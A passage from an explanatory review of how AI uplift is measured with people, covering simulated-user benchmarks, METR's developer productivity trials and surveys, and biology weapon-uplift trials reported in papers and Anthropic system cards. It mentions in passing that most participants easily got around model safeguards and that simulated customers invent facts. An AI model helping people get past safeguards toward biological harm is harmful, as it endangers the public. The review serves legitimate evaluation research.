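The ban on copying and pasting probably increased the first kind of failure. Chang and colleagues defend it by arguing that people with their own questions have nothing to copy. That is reasonable for a medical worry or a practical problem, but a student with an online worksheet could paste the whole question and score close to what the model scores alone.

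Among participants who first answered alone, 54% of wrong answers became right after they used the chatbot, and 10% of right answers became wrong. Participants also found the right answer to some questions that a model alone almost always got wrong. In nearly half of the conversations where this happened, the participant's wording had led the model to the right answer.

### How to build a simulated user

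Chang and colleagues built a simulated user that works in two steps:

1. The simulator receives the exam question and an instruction to write the first message that a human user would send to an AI system.
2. After each reply, it receives the conversation so far. If the conversation has answered the question, the simulator gives a letter. Otherwise, it writes the next message.

They first used GPT-4o with these instructions alone, and then trained it on real conversations. A conversation in which a person sent three messages provides four training examples: one for the first message, two for the later messages, and one for the final answer. The training data came from 237 questions, and the test used the other 159. The test compared how often simulated and real users got each question right, using correlation (higher is better) and average error (lower is better).

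| Method of predicting real users' accuracy | Correlation, GPT-4o | Average error | Correlation, Llama | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, free reply | 0.49 | 20 points | 0.61 | 20 points |
| IQA-EVAL's simulated user | 0.50 | 18 points | 0.43 | 22 points |
| Two-step simulator, untrained | 0.41 | 19 points | 0.39 | 23 points |
| Two-step simulator, trained | 0.63 | 15 points | 0.65 | 17 points |

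Chang and colleagues emphasize that training the simulator raised the correlation by 0.22 to 0.26. But the untrained simulator is a weak baseline, because it was little or no better than asking the model the question directly, without a simulated user. Compared with that simpler method, the trained simulator raised the correlation from 0.49 to 0.63 for GPT-4o and only from 0.61 to 0.65 for Llama.

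The untrained simulator's main fault was making too few human mistakes, so it greatly overestimated how well people would do. Training reduced the problem. The test used new questions but kept the same subjects, two models and kind of participant, so it doesn't show whether the simulator could predict how people would do with a new model, which is what a laboratory would want from it.

The Oxford researchers also compared real participants with simulated ones. They concluded that simulated interactions, in Nature Asia's words, "fail to predict" the difficulties that arise when real people use the models. A simulated user with medical knowledge may mention an important symptom that a member of the public would leave out, and may pick out the right diagnosis from a list.

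Real participants can be inexpensive. ChatBench paid its 650 participants at most about $4,100 in total, not counting Prolific's fees. Apart from any savings, simulated users are available immediately, and a developer can run the same conversations again after every change to a model.

### tau-bench: a simulated customer

Those advantages are useful in benchmarks for AI agents, which often have to talk to a customer while using software. The best-known example is tau-bench, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It has 115 tasks from an online shop and 50 from an airline, all run without human participants. Laboratories including OpenAI and Anthropic have published tau-bench results for their models.

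A task might be to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. A language model playing the customer receives the goal and some personal details. The agent being tested receives the company's rules, along with tools for reading and changing a database. The two exchange messages, and software checks the result when the conversation ends. The agent passes only if the database is in exactly the expected state and the agent gave the customer any information the task required.

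The simulated customer is part of the test, so its faults can affect the agent's score. *UserProxyBench* (2026), which scores the customer separately from the agent, warns that a simulated customer may reveal information too soon, invent facts or stop early. The agent then faces a different task than the designers intended, even if its score doesn't change. In tau²-bench, a later version of tau-bench, the customer can also act on the shared system, which creates more opportunities for such errors. Some developers also use simulated users in training, where an agent could learn habits that work only with an unusually patient customer.

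### Replacing the simulated customers with people

Two studies in 2026 put real people in the customer's place. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) first tested whether the choice of simulator affected the results. With GPT-4o as the agent throughout, the success rate on the shop tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A 9-point difference could easily change an agent's rank if developers used different simulators.

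They then recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 shop tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rate with simulated customers ranged evenly from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With American participants the average was 45.2%, which is fairly close, but only because larger errors in both directions partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, but with only 39.0% on those where its simulated success rate was 60%.

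The first of these errors is probably exaggerated. Seshadri and colleagues classified tasks by the results of five simulated runs, and an agent that can complete a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time. Some of the tasks at 0% were therefore probably possible for the agent. The error at 60% is harder to explain this way, though each level contained only three tasks.

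The differences between groups of people are more worrying. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. The difference between the dialect groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for education and experience with AI. A benchmark with one standard simulated customer does not reveal this kind of disparity.

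In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison with 451 people, 31 simulators and all 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time.

Differences in how real and simulated customers wrote may explain this. Real customers wrote short messages 29% of the time, while GPT-4o did so 1% of the time when playing the customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for real customers. Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number together at the start, while a real customer might just ask for help with a return. Zhou and colleagues describe the simulated conversations as an "easy mode" for the agent.

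Making a simulator more realistic was difficult. Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator from 0 to 100 for its similarity to people. The best reached 76.0, while one group of people scored 92.7 when compared with another. More capable models were not reliably better at playing a customer. When the researchers told one simulator to imitate the habits they had observed in people, some habits became more realistic, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Four models trained to imitate users or human behavior didn't close the gap either. Agents did worse with these simulators than with people, probably because the simulators were bad at following the task instructions.

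The human results are an imperfect standard because the participants were also playing a role. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and blamed the customer alone for 62% of them. A participant who forgets part of their written instructions will fail the task, but a real customer is less likely to forget why they contacted the shop. If a participant asks for the wrong thing and gets it, the database will end up in the wrong state. This may be one reason why participants in Zhou and colleagues' study thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that tau-bench marked as failures. Another is that some of the benchmark's answers are wrong, as earlier audits found.

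Neither study shows whether simulated customers cause agents to be ranked incorrectly, because each tested people with only one agent. If simulators raised every agent's score by 14 points, the scores would be too high but the ranking would still be right. The ranking would be wrong if some agents were especially good with cooperative customers and others with difficult ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents with simulators, then repeating fewer tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. Some proposals for testing human-AI pairs would likewise use simulated users only for screening.

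## METR's trials of AI help for software developers and researchers

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organization that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they are, paid programmers to do their own work, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. In the studies with simulated users, by contrast, even the real participants worked on tasks written by researchers. METR's first trial found that experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had saved them time. A follow-up produced no reliable estimate, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. In November 2026, METR tried a design with no unassisted group. This design can show which of two models helps people more, but not how much either one helps compared with working without AI.

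### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each task went through five steps:

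1. The developer described a real piece of work, such as fixing a bug, that would ideally take no more than two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and submitted the code to the project, where another developer typically reviewed it.
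5. The developer reported the time spent, including any changes after the review.

The developers defined the tasks before they knew whether they could use AI, so the assignment could not influence how they defined them. Some earlier field studies had instead counted lines of code or submissions, which AI can increase without getting more work done, for example by writing longer code or splitting one change into three.

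When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In the recordings that Becker and colleagues checked, developers didn't use AI in about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed. The 19% slowdown is therefore the effect of allowing AI, and the effect of using it was probably nearer 23%.

### How the trial compared times

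The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The trial expresses the effect of AI as a change in time:

change = average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI − 1

On simple averages, the change was +34%. But the coin tosses had happened to give the AI condition slightly harder tasks, judging by the developers' forecasts of how long each would take without AI. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression. The computer scientist Ben Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, explains it in plain terms, which come to roughly this:

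time = forecast × constant × AI factor × random variation

The AI factor is 1 for tasks without AI. For the other tasks, software finds the value that best fits the data, which was 1.19, the published slowdown of 19%. If the AI tasks would have taken about 13% longer even without AI, that alone would explain the difference between the two figures, since 1.34 ÷ 1.13 is about 1.19. Using ratios also keeps a few long tasks from dominating the result, because taking 30 minutes instead of 20 counts as much as taking three hours instead of two.

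The correction depends on the forecasts being informative, which they were: forecast and actual times had a correlation of 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so it only just excludes zero effect.

### Why developers felt faster

The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest, but wrong about whether AI would help. Becker and colleagues described the study to outside experts, who made the same mistake about AI.

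| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| Developers, forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

For a task that takes two hours without AI, these figures mean the developers expected to need 91 minutes with AI, later believed they had needed 96, and actually needed 143.

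The screen recordings partly show where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but they spent time writing prompts, waiting for replies and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting all the changes and doing the work by hand. Some said AI made work less tiring, so they may have confused ease with speed, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence either way.

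AI use was optional, so the developers could in principle have stopped whenever it slowed them down. Becker and colleagues think they kept using it because they were overconfident in the tools. That overconfidence probably didn't create the measured slowdown by distorting the hours the developers reported. Developers who believed that AI was saving time would, if anything, have reported too few hours for the tasks where they used it, which would make the slowdown look smaller.

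Like HALIE's crossword results, this gap is a good reason to distrust users' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

### Objections to the 19% figure

METR's trial had only 16 developers, although they did 246 tasks between them. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates the range of results that repeated trials might produce if the effect varied between them as much as it does in medical and economic trials. The range runs from 55% less time to 193% more, with a probability of 66% to 79% that AI slows people down. It is so wide largely because the assumed variation is borrowed from other fields. The reanalysis is still right that METR's interval of 2% to 39% does not cover all the ways the result might differ with other kinds of developers and projects.

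Recht objects that the usual comparison of two groups assumes that using AI on one task doesn't affect the result of another, and that the trial violates this assumption. Suppose a developer uses AI on Monday to understand an unfamiliar file, then changes the same file on Tuesday without AI. The second task goes faster because of the first, but the time saved is counted as a benefit of working without AI. Developers also chose the order of their tasks and might have done the ones without AI when they had the most energy. None of them told Becker and colleagues that they had done this, but the researchers couldn't rule it out. Other statistical methods also showed a slowdown, which makes an error in the calculations less likely, but they rely on the same recorded times and so don't address this problem.

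The developers also knew their code unusually well. Becker and colleagues list this among five factors that probably contributed to the slowdown, out of 21 that they examined. AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they knew best. On unfamiliar work it could help a lot, and one developer using a Git feature for the first time thought that AI had saved three hours. In an earlier experiment, programmers built a simple web server from scratch 56% faster with AI. The two results are compatible, because the model lacked the five years of knowledge that METR's developers had of their code, and writing a small new program doesn't require such knowledge.

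Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Those who had were slowed down about as much as the others, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. They mostly used leading models of the time. Becker and colleagues warned from the start that better models might produce a speed-up in the same setting, and the 2025 figure shouldn't be used as an estimate of AI's effect on programmers now.

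The trial can't show synergy, because it didn't test AI alone on the same tasks. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution but left out things such as documentation and tests.

### The follow-up and the developers who stayed away

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to find out how the effect was changing. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had been in the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they didn't trust them.

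| Trial and group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to a speed-up, but their intervals include zero. The change among the original developers is stronger evidence of a speed-up than either estimate alone. If the two trials were independent, a swing from +19% to −18% would happen by chance only about 2 times in 100. But the trials shared developers, so they weren't fully independent, and the 10 who returned may have differed from the six who didn't.

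The main problem was that people who expected a lot from AI increasingly refused to work without it half the time. Suppose ten developers each have a task that takes 100 minutes without AI. With AI, six of them need 95 minutes, while the other four, who are keen users, need only 50. The average with AI is then (6 × 95 + 4 × 50) ÷ 10 = 77 minutes, a saving of 23%. If three of the four keen users decline to take part, the average among the remaining seven is (6 × 95 + 50) ÷ 7, or about 89 minutes, and the measured saving falls to 11%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because these developers drop out before it takes place.

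In surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers also said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One described avoiding a task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. If that developer submitted only five other tasks, each taking 2 hours with or without AI, the trial would show no benefit. Including the avoided task would bring the total to 30 hours without AI and 12 with it, a saving of 60%.

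METR argues correctly that the bias has limits because only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, but the bias can still be large. In the first example, losing three developers in ten cuts the measured saving by more than half.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to put up with slow work. It may have done so to save money. At the first trial's average of two hours per task, 800 tasks would have cost about $240,000 at the old rate and $80,000 at the new one. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR believes that higher expectations of AI did more than the pay cut to drive people away, but pay and expectations changed at the same time, so the trial can't separate their effects.

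Developers also left some tasks unfinished after random assignment. They were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks in that group. If developers gave up on the tasks that were going slowest, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was.

### Counting hours when agents work in the background

By late 2025, many developers had moved from chatting with a model to giving whole tasks to AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex. They often did something else while an agent worked, which made it unclear how much time to report.

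Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an AI agent, does unrelated work for an hour while it runs, and then spends 20 minutes checking the result. The task took 90 minutes from start to finish, but only 30 minutes of the developer's attention. If it would have taken 60 minutes by hand, AI increased the time by 50% if the hour of unrelated work counts, and cut it by 50% if it doesn't. Total time matters for an urgent repair, and the developer's own time for someone with plenty of other work to do.

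METR thought this problem was less severe than the missing people and tasks. Overall, it judged that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier. It thought the new estimates were probably too low and were only very weak evidence of how large the benefit was.

The results may also be biased in the other direction. *Cyborg evals*, another LessWrong post, argues that an engineer used to AI is now slower without it than a similar engineer was before language models existed. Its hypothetical example is a task that took people 8 hours without AI in 2024 and now takes them 20. A control group like that would make AI look more useful than it is compared with the past. Whether this is an error depends on the purpose of the trial. A company deciding whether to take AI away from its staff should want to know how they would manage without it now, when they are out of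 practice. To measure how much AI has accelerated software development since 2022, an economist would need a control group that works as fast without AI as engineers did then, and such a group may no longer exist.

### Speed and value in the 2026 survey

METR has also used surveys, which are much cheaper to run than trials. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and it published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, at between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

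Gains in speed and gains in value differ because people change what they do when some kinds of work become faster. METR gives the example of an interactive dashboard that a researcher can now build quickly but that matters little to the project. In a related note, METR distinguishes between uplift on the tasks a person would have done anyway, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in value.

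An invented example shows how much these can differ. A researcher used to spend a 40-hour week on four analyses, each taking 10 hours and worth 10 points to the project. With AI, each analysis takes 8 hours, which leaves 8 hours free. The researcher uses them to build eight dashboards, each worth 1 point. Each dashboard takes an hour with AI and would have taken 10 hours by hand.

| Question | Calculation | Uplift |
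|---|---|---|
| How much faster are the old tasks? | 10 ÷ 8 | 1.25 times |
| How much longer would this week's work have taken without AI? | (4 × 10 + 8 × 10) ÷ 40 | 3 times |
| How much more valuable is the week's work? | (4 × 10 + 8 × 1) ÷ 40 | 1.2 times |

The researcher could truthfully report a threefold speed-up even though the project had gained only 20%. Value is therefore the better measure of whether AI is accelerating research, but it is harder to estimate because people have to imagine what they would have achieved in a different month with different tools.

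METR doubts that the answers are accurate. Its own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the gap between felt and measured speed in the first trial. Researchers examined seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. The researchers could inspect public work by only two of the seven, and concluded that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts may have been overrepresented.

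The respondents also estimated retrospectively that AI was making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, at about the time METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed, but the trial gives little reason to accept the estimate uncritically.

Despite these problems, METR recommends that AI companies run surveys of this kind, preferably asking managers rather than staff how much more the staff achieve with AI. Trials may become more expensive as models improve, because METR has to pay for the hours that people spend working without AI. At $150 an hour, METR would pay $300 for a task that takes 2 hours with AI and $3,000 if the same task takes 20 hours without it.

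### The 2026 pilot: two models and no control group

METR (2026) wrote in July that comparing researchers' productivity with and without AI would be ideal, but very difficult to do accurately. In its November pilot, described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant instead used AI and was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each had eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model to a particular use.)

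The main result was a 1.8-fold speed-up. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in 8 hours.

This design avoids several of the earlier problems. Nobody has to give up AI, so keen users have less reason to stay away, and nobody can hold back the tasks that suit AI best. Counting active human time also settles how to treat the hours when an agent works alone, though it could favor a model that runs for long between instructions. Some selection bias may return if METR repeats the study with a larger gap between the models, because people could be nearly as reluctant to work with an outdated model as with none.

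The 1.8 figure compares two groups that both used AI, so calculating uplift also requires knowing how fast people work without it. If people with Opus 4.6 did this task at 0.8 times the speed of people without AI, then people with Fable 5 would work at about 1.4 times the unassisted speed. If Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed, Fable 5 would raise it to 3.6 times the unassisted speed. The pilot's result fits either case. A series of such trials could in principle link each new model to the one before, back to a model tested against no AI. However, the errors would multiply along with the speed-ups, and each link would need similar tasks and people.

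A 1.8-fold speed-up also doesn't mean that the newer model's users ended up with a script 1.8 times as good, because improvements of this kind usually get harder to find. Users might cut a script's running time from 100 minutes to 40 in the first few hours, and only to 38 in the next few. Fable 5's users would then finish the day with a script only 5% faster than the one Opus 4.6's users had, despite having reached 40 minutes in little more than half the time.

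Showing synergy would also require results from the same models working alone on the same script. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* notes that METR's July study measured only AI working by itself. METR added a hypothetical curve for people and AI together, which did better than either alone, assuming that people would use AI wisely. That assumption needs testing, because ChatBench's participants often did worse than the model they were using.

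The choice of task also limits the result. Making a script faster gives a clear score that a person or an agent can check after every attempt. Much of research, such as deciding which experiment is worth running or noticing that a result is too good to be true, has no similar score. Fable 5's advantage might be smaller or larger on that kind of work. Recruiting more people for the same task would make the 1.8 estimate more precise, but testing whether it applies to research in general would require more tasks. METR published the work as a research note, a format it uses for unpolished updates that have had less review than its main papers.

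## Biology uplift trials, in published research and in system cards

Biology is one of the few areas where a frontier laboratory tests people with and without its models and publishes the results. These trials address the worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so they need an unassisted group, which METR left out of its latest design. Two public trials from February 2026 had very different results. In one, novices working in a physical laboratory were no more likely to complete a sequence of tasks with models than without them. In the other, novices with models did far better on written and coding problems than novices without them. Anthropic reported a smaller trial of its own for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but the system cards for the next two Mythos models do not include that trial.

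### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone first received four hours of general training in using language models.

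The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks modeled on the steps for producing a virus. The study used a virus that doesn't cause disease. Staff told participants the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and participants could try as often as they liked. The people who marked the results didn't know who had used a model.

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered success in all three central tasks as their main outcome. Four of the 77 people with models achieved it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), an uplift of −1.4 percentage points. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with models cutting people's chances of success by about three quarters or more than doubling them.

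The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence of safety.

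The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. An advantage that large would occur by chance about 6 times in 100. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a gap that would occur by chance only 2 or 3 times in 100. But the researchers tested several tasks in two versions of the sample, so one such result isn't very surprising even if models made no difference.

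After seeing the low success rates, Hong and colleagues also combined the five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. They stress the upper end, which makes an increase of more than about 2.6-fold unlikely. This bound is useful, but it still allows a rise from 5% to 13%.

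People with models also got further before they stopped, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. This suggests that models helped people get started, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step is also counted at the earlier ones.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think the models were helping them less, while participants without them increasingly thought a model would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The developers in METR's study overestimated how much AI helped them, but in this trial the people who overestimated its help were mostly those not using it.

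The trial can't measure synergy, because a language model can't do laboratory work with its own hands.

### Written and coding tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people on eight computer-based biology benchmarks. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python. Each typically did one long task, either with or without models. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

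Overall, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87. Starting from 5%, that means an assisted accuracy between roughly 12% and 27%, so the uplift is clear even at the low end. It varied a great deal between tests:

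| Test | Novices without models | Novices with models | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points |
| ABC-Bench, one coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points |

The last row is an exception, probably because participants in both groups received the scientific paper on which the task was based, so the control group already had the most important information. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants, and the models sometimes refused to help.

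Synergy was mostly zero or negative. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 25.3% and models alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the scores were 42.2% and 60.5%. On the Human Pathogen test, the two scores were nearly equal. As in ChatBench, many people would have scored higher by submitting the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

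The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, where assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended problems. This result is unreliable, however, because the exam's questions are public. A few participants found them online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early.

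Novices with models outscored experts without them on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, including the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts scored 22.2%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had plenty of time, so these results don't show that novices with models would beat experts given equal time.

Safeguards seem to have been little obstacle. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting around them. They may not all have succeeded, since someone might accept a refusal without mentioning it.

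### Why the results differ

The models explain little of the difference. Both studies took place around mid-2025 and gave participants much the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. If anything, the laboratory participants had an advantage, because their models had no safety filters.

The kind of task probably matters most. A participant can get full marks on a written test by copying a correct answer from the screen, but in a laboratory they must also carry out the advice, notice when something looks wrong and try again. Video may teach these skills better than text, which would explain YouTube's popularity.

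A lack of physical skill can't fully explain the failure, because some of it occurred in the written part of the work, where benchmarks suggest that models are strong. One of the laboratory tasks required participants to choose the right materials from a long list, and the models often recommended the wrong ones. Participants with models sent in their first requests sooner than the control group but were right about as often.

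The effect of a trial's length on uplift is harder to judge. The laboratory participants had up to 156 hours, which gave the control group many chances to find information and learn from mistakes. On computer-based tasks, the control group's scores hardly improved during a task, while the assisted group's scores usually rose. A longer trial may reduce uplift if people without models eventually catch up, but it can also increase uplift by giving assisted people time to finish work they would otherwise have abandoned.

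Skill at prompting may also have contributed. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study had experience testing language models, and some were professional red-teamers. The laboratory novices had four hours of training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. This doesn't rule out a benefit from better prompting, because people who were stuck may have asked the most questions.

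A company worried about misuse has to consider both results. The computer study shows that models can supply knowledge that novices lack, and the laboratory trial suggests that this knowledge was often not enough in 2025. Neither measured the gap between knowledge and laboratory success with the models of late 2026.

### Anthropic's virology protocol trial

Anthropic has run biology trials for its own releases since at least early 2025. The trials for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 had only 8 to 10 participants, according to Zhang and colleagues, and tested how well people could plan to acquire a biological weapon. The gains contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

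The trial in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview used a harder task. Biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defense had 16 working hours to write a complete plan for a difficult virology procedure that other scientists had already published. Graders marked each plan on a 96-point scale and checked it for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. The trial used versions of the models without the usual safeguards.

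| Group | Size | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 people | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Anthropic reports that people with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six people who had only the internet. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card's risk tests, gives average scores of 27% of the available points for the control group and 68% for the model alone. Uplift was positive, but there is no sign of synergy, because the model alone scored higher than any other group. It also had slightly fewer critical failures than the people using it, although five runs are too few to show that the people made things worse.

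The small groups also make it hard to compare models. People with Opus 4.6 averaged more critical failures than people with the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may have been less helpful, but the Opus 4.5 group also had four days to use their 16 hours, instead of three, and a few unusually good or bad plans could shift the average of a group of ten. A few such plans could also have affected the 2.3-failure improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, though those two groups both had three days.

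Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures per plan would be a notable result. This threshold is cautious, since a plan with even one critical failure wouldn't work. Mythos Preview's users averaged well above it. Their best plan had two critical failures, and nobody produced a complete plan. But finding no successes among 12 people is only limited evidence that success is rare. If 20% of such people could succeed, a group of 12 would contain no successes about 7% of the time.

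### How the trial entered the risk decision

Anthropic's safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic harm. The higher threshold, CB-2, covers new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

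The virology trial is part of the evidence on CB-1, but its participants were much better qualified than the people that threshold describes. The trial is therefore more useful for ruling out the danger than for confirming it. If biologists with doctorates can't write a working plan with the model's help, undergraduates probably can't either, but the biologists' success wouldn't have shown that undergraduates could do the same.

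Although the trial result fell short of the threshold, Anthropic judged that it was hard to be confident either way about CB-1, and applied strong safeguards. Experts who had questioned the model at length typically thought it would save a specialist meaningful time, and it had passed the company's threshold on several automated tests. A poor result for the model in the trial could not by itself have led to weaker safeguards.

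A second trial contributed to Anthropic's conclusion that the model fell short of CB-2. Ten biologists with doctorates each had up to 16 hours to develop a catastrophic scenario with the model's help, and outside experts found technical gaps in even the best plans. Anthropic calls this an uplift trial, but all ten participants had the model, so graders had to judge how much it had contributed without seeing what similar people would have written alone.

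Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release mainly because of its ability to attack computer systems, not because of the results of either trial.

### What happened to the trial after Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, published two months later, does not include the virology protocol trial. By then, Anthropic was treating its strongest models as CB-1 unless there was compelling evidence that they were not. Another trial of a known procedure would probably not have changed the safeguards, while whether a model reached CB-2 had become a much closer call.

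The tests with people had changed accordingly. Five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced user of language models, worked on catastrophic scenarios with the model. None produced a plan without critical gaps. Anthropic reports significant uplift in a chemistry trial that did have a control group, but that group had only three chemists, who used just the internet, compared with seven who used the model.

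Anthropic was most worried by the result of an exercise with a beneficial purpose. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams outperformed all three specialist teams, and Anthropic inferred from this that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

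This result is striking, but six teams are too few to support a strong conclusion. If all the teams were equally good, non-specialists would take the top two places 20% of the time. The trial also had no group without the model, so the specialists might not have won without it. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but METR's first trial is a reason to be wary of such estimates.

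Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2 but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It released the public version of the same model, Claude Fable 5, with added filters that restrict advanced biology research. The tests with people do seem to have influenced this release.

Anthropic also did not list the virology trial among its tests for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. It explains in the model's card that it may omit uplift trials for models that "do not push the frontier", because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. Mythos 5.1 was the company's most capable model overall, but its gains in biology over Mythos 5 were modest. Anthropic repeated the crop exercise, this time with five biologists, and the specialists did slightly better. The change may have nothing to do with the model, since replacing one or two people could easily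 reverse such a small difference.

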